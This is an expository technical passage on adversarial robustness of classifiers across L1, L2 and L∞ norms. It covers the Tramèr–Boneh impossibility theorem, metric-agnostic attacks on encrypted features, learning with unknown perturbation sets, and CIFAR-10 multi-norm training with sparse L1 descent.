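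| Most accurate combination | 98.8% | 6.4% | 89.8% | 6.4% |
| Always "+1" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both budgets are small relative to the inputs in this task. A change of 0.04 is one twenty-fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation, and a typical input has an L1 norm of about 8,000. Even so, the rule that does not use its input has the highest union accuracy of the four rules.

### Why every classifier fails

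In each row of the table, the accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds for every classifier on this task when the L∞ budget is $2\eta$ and the L1 budget is 2. They state the result as an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, and they call two perturbation types with this property mutually exclusive. The union accuracy is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same answer.

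The proof uses only one perturbation from each attacker. Consider an input of class $+1$. Its strong feature usually equals $+1$, and its weak features have a mean of $+\eta$. The L∞ attacker subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak feature, which changes their mean to $-\eta$, and does not change the strong feature. The perturbed input has a strong feature typical of class $+1$ and weak features typical of class $-1$.

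For an input of class $-1$, the L1 attacker reverses the sign of the strong feature, which is a change of 2 in L1 distance, and leaves the weak features alone. The altered input again has a strong feature typical of class $+1$ and weak features typical of class $-1$. The two altered inputs follow the same probability distribution, but their correct labels are opposite.

No classifier can tell them apart. If it answers $+1$ on a fraction $a$ of this distribution, it is right on a fraction $a$ of the inputs from the L∞ attacker and on $1-a$ of those from the L1 attacker. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged, where the classifier answers $+1$ on a fraction $b$ of the altered inputs. Since the classes are equally common, the accuracies under the two perturbations are

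$$\tfrac12(a + 1 - b) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(b + 1 - a),$$

and these add up to 1. An attacker who searches for the best perturbation can only do better, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 1.

The argument does not depend on the classifier's training method, its size, the amount of training data or the value of $p$. Even a strong feature that is always right on unaltered inputs would not help, because the L1 attacker can still reverse it. On MNIST, by contrast, weak training attacks explained part of the shortfall.

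Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms. Reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm, while shifting all the weak features takes one of size $2\eta\,d^{1/p}$ in $L_p$ (where $p$ now denotes the norm). In the example, this second size is 400 in L1, 4 in L2, 0.4 in L4 and 0.04 in L∞. If $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the summing rule equally accurate, the size needed to shift the weak features rises with $d$ when $p<2$ and falls when $p>2$. In L2 it stays at 4, so a higher dimension does not make either kind of feature safer relative to the other. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that there is a conflict nearly as strong between L∞ perturbations and small rotations.

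Tsipras and colleagues designed the task to show a different conflict, the one between L∞ robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. They prove that a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under an L∞ budget of $2\eta$. With $p = 0.9$ the limit is $9\delta$, so a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs is right on at most 9% under attack. This happens because high accuracy on unaltered inputs requires the weak features, which the L∞ attacker controls completely.

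They also show how adversarial training affects a support vector machine on this task when the weak features are somewhat stronger, with means of at least 0.04 when $d = 10{,}000$. Ordinary training gives it a clean accuracy above 99% but an accuracy below 1% under the L∞ attack. Training against L∞ perturbations gives it an accuracy of $p$ with or without the attack, the same as the rule that uses only the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 defeats that rule every time. L∞ training thus makes the classifier stop relying on the features that resist L1 attacks. Similarly, it left the MNIST network easier to fool with a few changed pixels than an undefended one.

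### When the attacker's metric differs from the data's

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the attacker. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, build this into their definitions. They scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it useful if $\mathbb E[y f(x)]$, its correlation with the correct label, is positive. They call it robust, for a given set $\Delta$ of perturbations, if

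$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. The correlation must survive the worst perturbation of each input. In the example above, the strong feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The L∞ attacker lowers it to 0.76, and the L1 attacker to −1.2. For the scaled sum of the weak features the correlation is 0.89, which falls to −0.89 under the L∞ attack and hardly changes under the L1 attack.

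Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples arise in this way, from a network's sensitivity to patterns that really do predict the label. They make the argument exact for two classes that follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier answers with the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It in effect measures distance by the Mahalanobis metric,

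$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

which counts a change in units of the data's own standard deviation in that direction. The attacker's budget, however, is in L2, which treats all directions alike.

An example with two independent features shows the effect. Let the first have a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, and let the second have a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class better because its means are two standard deviations from zero instead of one. The most accurate classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. But an L2 change of 0.2 is four standard deviations of the second feature, enough to move it from one class mean to the other. An attacker who can make changes of that size reduces the accuracy to 9.0%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 84.1%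 of the time without an attack and 78.8% under the same attack.

Ilyas and colleagues derive how much the attacker can add to the loss when each unit of perturbation carries a penalty $C$. If $\sigma_i$ are the variances of the data along its main directions, their formula is equivalent to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

Each term in the sum becomes very large as its variance falls towards $1/C$, so the directions in which the data vary least contribute most of the vulnerability. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. In that case, the Mahalanobis metric is a rescaled L2 metric.

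Adversarial training changes the metric that the classifier learns. It leaves the learned mean as it was, but for small enough budgets it replaces the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the attacker's budget rises. With no attacker $\lambda$ is infinite and $\Sigma_r$ equals $\Sigma$. As $\lambda$ falls, the identity matrix, which corresponds to the L2 metric, counts for more. For illustration, $\lambda = 10$ in the two-feature case gives weights of 0.84 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 40. The classifier is then right 86.4% of the time without an attack and 79.3% under the L2 budget of 0.2.

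The analysis covers only L2 attackers. It suggests but does not prove that robustness so often fails to carry over because adversarial training moves the classifier's metric towards that of the attacker used in training, and another attacker's metric may lie in a different direction. This provably happens with L∞ training on the task with one strong feature.

### Two concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make a geometric argument about L2 and L∞ in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They model each class as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space and consider the boundary made up of the points equally far from both surfaces. The position of this boundary depends on the norm used to measure distance.

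Their example is two concentric spheres, one for each class. Let the radii be 1 and 3, in a space of 10,000 dimensions. In L2 the boundary midway between them is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from all the data. To find a point on the L∞ boundary, place a cube, which is the shape of an L∞ ball, on top of the inner sphere, and let it grow until its corners touch the outer one. If $\Delta$ is half the cube's side and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the radii, then

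$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (r_1+2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2,$$

which gives $\Delta \approx 0.028$. The cube stays this small because its corners are about 100 times as far from its centre as its faces. The centre of the cube lies on the L∞ boundary, just 0.028 above the top of the inner sphere. An L2 attacker who starts there can cross this boundary with a change about 36 times smaller than the L2 boundary would require, and the gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

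The spheres do not establish Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. They define a boundary's robustness as its smallest distance from any data point, and by that definition the sphere of radius 2 is optimal in L∞ as well as L2. Every data point is at an L2 distance of at least 1 from it, and therefore at an L∞ distance of at least $1/\sqrt d = 0.01$. No boundary can do better, because along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the two classes are only 0.02 apart in L∞. The example does show that training a boundary to lie midway between the classes in L∞ can leave it needlessly close to the data in L2. A defender could avoid that by choosing a different boundary, but no classifier avoids the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh prove.

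In experiments, networks that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained for L∞ robustness did become less robust in L2 as the dimension rose. They expect the two boundaries to differ wherever the surfaces curve, so they reject the criticism that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues overfits L∞. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, like those in related geometric work, used synthetic data and small datasets.

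### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem of Tramèr and Boneh is sensitive to the budgets. They keep the same weak features, make the strong feature right about 97.7% of the time, and change the budgets to 0.03 in L∞ and 3 in L1. For $d = 10{,}000$, the classifier

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + 0.02\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

then has a union accuracy of at least 65%. Its use of $\mathrm{sign}(x_0)$ limits what the L1 attacker can gain. Reversing the strong feature lowers the support for the correct class by 6, and pushing it further achieves nothing, so the attacker must waste the rest of the budget on weak features that it hardly affects. The L∞ attacker also lowers the support by 6, by shifting all the weak features. Either way the classifier is usually right if the weak features contributed a little more than 3 to begin with, and on average they contribute 4. No linear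 classifier can exceed 50% at these budgets. A reduction of a quarter in the L∞ budget is thus enough to remove the impossibility, even with a larger L1 budget, but only for classifiers that are not linear.

The result depends just as much on the data. If each input contained five copies of the strong feature, a majority vote among them would be right 90% of the time under either of the original budgets. An L1 attacker would have to change the signs of at least three copies, which would take a total change of more than 3. Natural images contain a good deal of this kind of redundancy. A dog's ears, muzzle and outline all indicate a dog, and an attacker cannot remove them all by changing a few pixels.

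Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their hypothesis, which experiments can test, is that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features.

Some evidence supports it. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier for MNIST gives weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while an adversarially trained one ignores them. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels looked random. A network trained on this data still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original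 data and about 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that predicts the class of unaltered images. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that were at first sceptical of these findings later replicated and extended them.

The evidence does not show that the conflict between norms is unavoidable on real images. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite perturbations that exploit no predictive feature. They also describe a distribution on which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, although adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust one. The MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms had a union accuracy of 52.4%, whereas always answering with the same digit scores about 11%. So at those budgets, L1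 and L∞ perturbations of MNIST digits are not mutually exclusive in the theorem's sense. The trade-offs measured on colour photographs are even milder.

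## An attacker who picks the distance after the classifier is trained

On Tramèr and Boneh's task, a classifier can resist L1 or L∞ attacks, but none can resist both. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task on which one classifier resists attacks under every metric in a large class, but it takes an enormous amount of storage. For any single metric in the class, a small classifier is enough if the defender knows the metric before training, but every small classifier fails if the attacker chooses the metric after training.

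Defenders seldom know the target metric, the one that limits the attacker. A person may overlook a few altered pixels or a slight shift or rotation of the picture, and no single metric describes all of these changes exactly. Earlier impossibility proofs had assumed a metric that is fixed and publicly known. One such proof takes a task that no efficient algorithm can learn, puts each input into an error-correcting code that survives a few altered bits, and adds one bit that gives the class, so unaltered inputs are trivial to classify. An attacker who flips that bit leaves only the coded part, which no efficient classifier can use. Knowing the metric does not help this defender, but Döttling and colleagues wanted a task on which the defender's success depends on knowing it.

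Such a task needs a limit on the size of the classifier. Without one, the defender could store the whole training set and train a robust classifier for the metric once it became known. The task therefore requires the model, meaning everything that training passes on to the classifier, to take up far fewer bits than the training data.

### Protected and unprotected features

Let an input $x$ consist of $n$ features, each with finitely many possible values. The ordinary Hamming distance counts the features in which two inputs differ, as L0 does. The weighted version charges a separate price $w_i$ for each feature:

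$$\Delta_w(x,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb 1[x_i \neq z_i].$$

The attacker's perturbation must have a size below 1. Döttling and colleagues use only two prices, which depend on a set $T$ of features:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \in T\\ 1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten features, six of them in $T$, altering all four features outside $T$ moves the input a distance of 0.4. Altering a single feature inside $T$ moves it a distance of 1, which is over the limit. Choosing this metric therefore amounts to listing the features that the attacker may not change. In real systems such as malware detectors, some features are also harder to change than others, though the difference is seldom so sharp.

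Each set $T$ of a given size $t$ defines one metric in the class. An attacker who can choose any of these metrics can rewrite any $n-t$ features, so a classifier that withstands attacks under every metric in the class also withstands an L0 budget of $n-t$ features. The theorem concerns how much storage a defender saves by knowing in advance which $n-t$ features the attacker can rewrite.

### Three encrypted features

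Take $n=3$ and let $T$ have two members, so that the attacker can rewrite one feature. The class $b$ is 0 or 1, and each of the three features is an encryption of $b$ under its own secret key. The encryption is randomised, so encrypting the same bit twice gives two different strings. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can determine whether a string encrypts 0 or 1. Each key is $\ell$ bits long, far longer than the features. Suppose for now that the defender receives all three keys instead of training examples, but the model can store only one.

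A defender who knows $T$ stores the key to a feature that the attacker cannot change. The classifier decrypts that feature and is always right.

A defender who does not know $T$ must still commit to one key, say the second. The attacker then picks the metric that protects the first and third features, and replaces the second with an encryption of the opposite class. This moves the input a distance of 1/3 in that metric, well within the budget. The classifier decrypts the second feature and gives the wrong answer every time. The other two features still encrypt the correct class, but the classifier lacks the keys to read them. The attacker can find out which key is stored by trying each of the three features in turn.

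A classifier large enough to store all three keys can decrypt every feature and take a majority vote. The attacker can corrupt only one of the three votes, whichever metric applies.

| Keys in the model | Attacked inputs, metric known before training | Attacked inputs, metric chosen after training |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always right | Always wrong |
| All three, majority vote | Always right | Always right |

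The defender with a single key fails only for lack of room.

### Finding the features that matter

The full construction has $n$ features and uses public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt with a short public key but only the holder of the long secret key can decrypt. The attacker needs public-key encryption to create new features without any secret keys. The attacker can also query the classifier freely but cannot look inside it.

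Suppose that the attacker wants inputs of class 0 to receive the answer 1. The attack of Döttling and colleagues then runs as follows.

1. The attacker makes many inputs of class 1, in which every feature encrypts 1, and measures how often the classifier answers 1.
2. The attacker makes the first feature encrypt 0 instead and measures again.
3. If the rate hardly changes, the attacker keeps this flip in all later tests. If it changes noticeably, the attacker undoes the flip and lists the feature as sensitive.
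4. The attacker does the same for the second feature, with any earlier flip still in place, and so on through all $n$.
5. The attacker chooses a metric that leaves every listed feature unprotected.
6. Given a genuine input of class 0, the attacker rewrites only the listed features, as encryptions of 1.

The last step works because the tests have established that the classifier still outputs 1 when the listed features encrypt 1 and all the others encrypt 0. A genuine input of class 0 has encryptions of 0 everywhere, so rewriting the listed features as encryptions of 1 produces such an input. Döttling and colleagues test both classes together, which gives one list and one metric for attacks in either direction.

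The attacker must keep the earlier flips. Consider a task with five features and a model that contains the first three keys and takes a majority vote. Flipping any one feature of an unaltered input leaves at least two correct votes, so testing each feature separately would find nothing. If the attacker keeps the flips, the first has no effect and stays in place. Flipping the second feature as well reverses the vote, so the attacker undoes that flip and lists the feature. The same happens with the third. Flipping the fourth and fifth has no effect. The attacker therefore needs to rewrite only the second and third features, which is allowed under the metric that protects the other three.

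The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix has the last step backwards. It leaves the sensitive features alone and rewrites the ones that had no effect, which would exceed the budget because the chosen metric penalizes changes to exactly those features. The main text has the correct version.

The attack is theoretically efficient because the number of queries grows only polynomially, but it is far from practical in the worst case. The small changes that the attacker accepts can add up over $n$ features, so each estimate has to be very precise. With 10,000 features and the paper's illustrative security parameter of 1,000, the appendix's sampling rule would require nearly $10^{18}$ queries to keep the total change below a quarter. This worst case applies to a classifier that depends slightly on many features or answers partly at random. If every flip either reverses the answer or has no effect,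 as with the majority vote, a few queries per feature are enough.

### Why a small model depends on few features

The attacker can use the list only if it is short enough that some metric in the class leaves everything on it unprotected. The size of the model guarantees that the list is short enough.

Suppose that flipping feature $i$ noticeably changes the classifier's answers. The classifier can then distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 under key $i$. With the right kind of encryption, this is possible only if the model contains the whole key in some form, and an efficient procedure can extract the key from it. If the classifier is sensitive to $k+1$ features, the procedure recovers $k+1$ keys, which are $(k+1)\ell$ random bits. Random bits cannot be compressed. A model of at most

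$$(k+1)\,\ell - \lambda$$

bits would be at least $\lambda$ bits too short, and the chance of recovering the keys from it anyway is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, a number that sets the strength of the encryption. Such a model can therefore be sensitive to at most $k$ features.

Ordinary encryption would not support this argument, even with very long keys. Its standard guarantee assumes that the opponent knows nothing about the secret key, but here the defender sees every key in full and can store any summary of them. A long key might also have a short substitute that decrypts just as well, and a defender could store thousands of these in a small model.

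Big-key encryption removes this possibility. *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) presents practical schemes of this kind, designed to protect users against malware that tries to smuggle out their keys. The schemes make the key enormously long, which takes up much more storage but hardly slows encryption. Döttling and colleagues adapt the idea to public-key encryption and apply it to the defender, who is now the one trying to manage with less than the full key.

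They call the property they need key-knowledge security. One party sees the public and secret keys and writes a hint of any length. A second party receives the hint, the public key and an encryption of a random bit, and tries to guess the bit. The scheme is secure if an efficient procedure can recover the complete secret key from any hint that lets the second party guess noticeably better than chance. In the theorem, the learner is the first party, the model is the hint, and the classifier is the second party.

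Their scheme achieves this with a hash function, which reduces a long string to a short fingerprint. The secret key is a random string of $\ell$ bits, and the public key includes its fingerprint. Anyone can encrypt a bit so that only someone with a string matching the fingerprint can decrypt it. Finding a second matching string is infeasible, so decryption requires the secret key itself. The public key and the encrypted features stay short however long the secret key is.

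Real learners receive examples rather than keys, so Döttling and colleagues make the keys recoverable from the examples. They treat all the secret information as the coefficients of a polynomial and attach to each example the polynomial's value at one random point. Enough examples determine the polynomial and hence all the keys. This adds only $2\lambda$ bits to each example.

### The theorem and its numbers

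Take $\ell$ much larger than $n$ and $\lambda$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Döttling and colleagues prove that there are a two-class task and a class of metrics with these properties:

- Each input takes about $n\lambda$ bits.
- If the learner knows the metric, a model of about $\ell$ bits is enough for robust classification.
- A model of $n\ell$ bits is enough for robust classification in every metric of the class.
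- For every efficient classifier with a model smaller than $\frac n2\ell$ bits, an efficient attacker can choose a metric from the class and fool it.

The factor of one half comes from the majority vote, which works only if more than half of the features are protected. The attacker can therefore rewrite just under half of them. Apart from a negligible margin of $\lambda$ bits, a model smaller than $\frac n2\ell$ bits cannot be sensitive to more features than that.

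The positive and negative parts use different standards of robustness, which makes the result stronger. The robust classifiers in the second and third parts keep their accuracy under every allowed perturbation. In the last part, the attacker makes the classifier assign altered inputs to the wrong class almost as often as it assigns genuine members to that class, which is a worse failure than lower accuracy alone.

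As an illustration, the paper sets $n \approx 10^4$, $\lambda = 10^3$, $\ell = 10^{10}$ and $k = n/4$, where $k$ is the number of features that the attacker may rewrite. It then gives $2.5\cdot10^{12}$ as the size below which no classifier is robust. The formulas give a larger number:

$$k\ell = 2{,}500 \cdot 10^{10} = 2.5\cdot 10^{13}, \qquad \tfrac n2\,\ell = 5{,}000\cdot 10^{10} = 5\cdot 10^{13}.$$

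The printed figure is ten times smaller than the bound for $k = n/4$, and twenty times smaller than the bound in the theorem, which the appendix repeats. It is probably a slip in the exponent. It does no harm to the argument, since a statement about models smaller than $2.5\cdot10^{12}$ bits is still true, only weaker than it needs to be. The corrected sizes are:

| | Formula | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
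| One input | $n\lambda$ | $10^7$ | 1.25 MB |
| Model for one known metric | $\ell$ | $10^{10}$ | 1.25 GB |
| Bound with a quarter of the features open to attack | $\frac n4\ell$ | $2.5\cdot10^{13}$ | 3.1 TB |
| Bound with just under half open to attack | $\frac n2\ell$ | $5\cdot10^{13}$ | 6.25 TB |
| Model with every key | $n\ell$ | $10^{14}$ | 12.5 TB |

When a quarter of the features are open, the defender does not need every key. A majority vote over 5,001 keys withstands any 2,500 corrupted features and takes about $5\cdot10^{13}$ bits, twice the lower bound. Not knowing the metric before training therefore multiplies the necessary storage by a factor between 2,500 and 5,001.

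Döttling and colleagues conclude that on some tasks the only workable strategy is essentially to include all the training data in the model. This fits the simplified setting, where the training data are the keys, but is an overstatement for a learner that works from examples. The keys total $10^{14}$ bits and each example reveals about $10^3$ of them, so the learner needs about $10^{11}$ examples, or $10^{18}$ bits of raw data. A model that stores every key is 10,000 times smaller than the raw data, though still 10,000 times larger than a model for one known metric.

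### How far the result reaches

The task is artificial, mainly because reading each feature takes so much storage. A classifier needs another $10^{10}$ bits of key to use one more encrypted feature, while a linear classifier needs only another weight, perhaps 32 bits, to use one more pixel. If the 10,000 features were unencrypted, a classifier could take a majority vote over all of them with almost no storage, and the gap in the theorem would vanish. The bound proves that on some tasks a small model cannot be robust in every metric. It does not establish whether any natural task is one of these, or how large a robust image classifier has to be.

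Whether the metric is chosen before or after training matters at least as much as whether the defender knows it. Suppose the metric is fixed before training and leaves 2,500 of the 10,000 features open to attack, but the defender does not know which. The defender can store 101 keys chosen at random and take a majority vote. The attacker then needs at least 51 of the 101 corresponding features to be open. On average about 25 are, and the chance of 51 or more is below one in a million. This model takes about $10^{12}$ bits, one twenty-fifth of the bound. It fails only against an attacker who first finds out which features it depends on and then obtains a metric that opens most of them to attack.

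An attacker can realistically find out where a trained classifier is weak. Researchers routinely test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is fixed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks that defeated thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had also tried to use such attacks. It is less plausible that the attacker could obtain a metric that matches those weaknesses, if "metric" means how hard each feature is to change in practice, because an attacker can rarely control this. A match is more plausible when there are many attackers who find different features easy to change, since one of them is then likely to find the classifier's weak features easy. Much the same is true of a single attacker with several methods, each of which makes different features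 easy to change.

The size limit also has to cover everything the defender keeps, because a defender with a small deployed model and an archive of the training data can retrain once the metric becomes apparent. The theorem applies to a defender who trains once, discards the data and never changes the model.

### Learning from successful attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies defenders who can respond to the attacker. The learner does not know which perturbations the attacker can make, and the results hold for any set of them, even one that no metric describes. The learner picks classifiers from a fixed collection $\mathcal H$. The main assumption is that at least one classifier in $\mathcal H$ withstands every perturbation the attacker can make.

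In the online model of Montasser and colleagues, the attacker knows the current classifier and tries to fool it. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct class, and may update the classifier. They show that the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of $\mathcal H$, which is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when inputs arrive one at a time and some classifier in $\mathcal H$ labels them all correctly. The proof is short because every successful attack is a mistake of this kind.

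For example, a learner might choose among 1,024 threshold classifiers, each of which answers $+1$ for numbers up to its own cut-off and $-1$ beyond it. The learner always uses the classifier with the middle cut-off among those still possible. Every mistake rules out at least half of them, so only one is left after ten successful attacks. That one is robust by assumption, and the learner finds it without having to work out what the attacker's perturbations have in common.

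The learner needs to see attacks here. For the same 1,024 classifiers, Montasser and colleagues prove that some attacker can always succeed about five times, even if the learner knows the distribution of unaltered inputs perfectly, so more clean data cannot bring the number below that. For other collections of classifiers, their lower bound on successful attacks is far below their upper bound, and they leave open how much extra data might help.

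On the task with encrypted features, updating the model changes the outcome completely. Suppose the attacker chooses a metric with 2,500 open features to defeat a model with one key, and must then keep that metric. After each successful attack, the defender discards the key and draws another at random from an archive. Each new key has about a three in four chance of belonging to a protected feature, so the attacker succeeds 1.3 times on average and at most 2,500 times. The deployed model never contains more than one key. If the attacker can switch to a new metric after every update, the attacks never end. The assumption of Montasser and colleagues fails in that case, because no classifier with a single key withstands all the metrics.

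Many defenders cannot afford to learn from real attacks and want a finished classifier before release. For them, Montasser and colleagues assume a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes any classifier and example and either returns a successful perturbation or guarantees that none exists. Their basic algorithm goes through the training examples and sends the current classifier to the oracle with each one. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, the learner updates on it. The algorithm stops after a complete pass without a single success. If $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, it needs about

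$$m = O\!\left(\frac{L + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

training examples and $mL$ calls to the oracle to produce a classifier that, with probability $1-\delta$, has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ under attack. A more elaborate algorithm often needs fewer examples but may need exponentially more calls. To cover several norms at once, the defender builds an oracle for each norm and calls them in turn.

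This procedure resembles adversarial training but assumes a perfect attack oracle, which finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists. Such an oracle generally requires too much computation, and PGD can miss perturbations, as it did on the MNIST network in L1 and L2. Montasser and colleagues therefore also treat imperfect attacks. In that case, the learner releases a classifier once it has withstood a long enough series of attempts, but the guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and a stronger one may succeed much more often. They say their methods may not be easy to implement yet, but suggest that a general way to turn any new attack into a defence could at least shorten the time it takes to respond.

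Relying on the Littlestone dimension is also a severe restriction. If the cut-off in the example can lie anywhere on a continuous line, the attacker can keep halving the remaining interval forever, so the dimension is infinite even though the classifiers are just as simple. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) avoid this in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* by assuming that the defender knows a class of perturbation types that includes the true one. They replace the Littlestone dimension with the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for cut-offs on a line.

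The defender needs no attacks if the norm is known, only the radius is uncertain, and some classifier in $\mathcal H$ is perfectly robust at the true radius. The defender can then look for the largest radius at which some classifier withstands every perturbation of the training examples, because robustness at a larger radius includes robustness at a smaller one. Lechner and colleagues show that if no classifier is perfectly robust, examples alone are not enough, but a perfect attack oracle makes learning possible. The result with the oracle extends to a finite number of norms, each with an unknown radius, but not to arbitrary classes of perturbations. For some of those classes, they show that the oracle does not help.

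For such cases they let the classifier abstain, with a penalty only when the input is unaltered. The learner can then train a classifier for each metric the attacker might pick and answer only where all of them agree. On the encrypted features, a model with 2,501 keys can refuse whenever the decrypted votes differ. An attacker who can rewrite 2,500 features cannot corrupt every vote, so the model never gives a wrong answer, whichever metric the attacker picks. This model needs just over $2.5\cdot10^{13}$ bits, which is about half as many as the majority vote needs and almost exactly the size below which every model fails. However, the attacker can force a refusal on any input by rewriting a single feature that the model reads and the metric allows the attacker to change.

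## Colour-image classifiers trained in one norm and in several

Defenders of image classifiers usually work with a short list of known norms, so they can measure how much robustness carries over from one norm to another and can train on several at once. The results are less extreme on colour photographs than on MNIST. Networks often lose much of their robustness when the attacker changes the norm, but training on two or three norms together recovers a good part of it.

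### L1 attacks on an L∞-trained network

In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh compared L∞ and L1 training on CIFAR-10, using the same wide residual network as Mądry and colleagues. Their L∞ budget was 4/255, half the customary value. Their L1 budget was 2000/255 (about 7.8, compared with the customary 12), which is enough to turn two pixels from black to white. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under the strongest attack on each image.

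| Trained on | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L1, 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, equal weight | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, most damaging | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The L∞-trained network correctly classifies 71.0% of the images under L∞ attack but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. Its union accuracy is also 16.4%, so every image it classified correctly under the L1 attacks was also classified correctly under the L∞ attack.

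Robustness carries over much better in the other direction. The L1-trained network keeps 53.4% accuracy in L∞, whereas the L1-trained MNIST network had none. The low L∞ budget probably explains part of this difference. Each pixel can change by only 4/255 here, but the MNIST networks had to withstand changes of 0.3, nearly twenty times as large.

Gradient masking doesn't seem to distort these results as it did on MNIST. Against the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, two gradient attacks reduced L1 accuracy to 19.4% and 17.6%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, by far the strongest on MNIST, reduced it only to 52.7%. The L1 figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they may be loose because they predate Croce and Hein's corrected L1 attack by two years.

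### Sparse L1 descent

PGD's steepest step in L1 changes only one value, so 20 steps can change at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The elastic-net attack finds good L1 perturbations but is too slow to use in training.

Tramèr and Boneh designed sparse L1 descent to fill this gap. The attacker chooses a step length $\gamma$ and a percentile $q$, starts with the perturbation $r = 0$, and repeats four operations:

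1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + r$.
2. Set $e_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ for every value whose gradient is at or above the $q$-th percentile in absolute size, and $e_i = 0$ for the rest.
3. Add $\gamma\, e/\|e\|_1$ to $r$. This step has an L1 length of $\gamma$, divided equally among the selected values.
4. If $r$ is now over the budget, replace it with the nearest point in the L1 ball.

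With $q$ at the 99th percentile, each step changes about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image. When several gradients are of similar size, this raises the loss almost as much as changing only the value with the largest gradient. Suppose an image has only four values, with gradients of 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, and $\gamma = 1$. The steepest step changes the first value by 1 and should raise the loss by about 0.9. If the attacker instead selects the top half, the first two values change by 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss should rise by about 0.85. The expected rise is slightly smaller, but the attacker makes progress on two values with one gradient computation.

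The projection in the last operation reduces the size of every change by the same amount until the sizes add up to no more than the budget. With a budget of 0.6, the changes of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.3 and −0.3. Any change smaller than the reduction becomes zero, which keeps the perturbation sparse.

If a pixel value is already at 0 or 1 and its gradient points outside that range, the attack skips it and applies the step to other values. This wastes less of the step, but the attack still projects onto the whole ball rather than the part within the pixel limits. Croce and Hein later corrected this fault.

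Sparse L1 descent raised the loss on an undefended network far more than steepest descent did, if $q$ was well chosen. It was about as strong as the elastic-net attack on the adversarially trained networks. For example, the two attacks left the network in the last row of the table with 63.1% and 63.0% accuracy.

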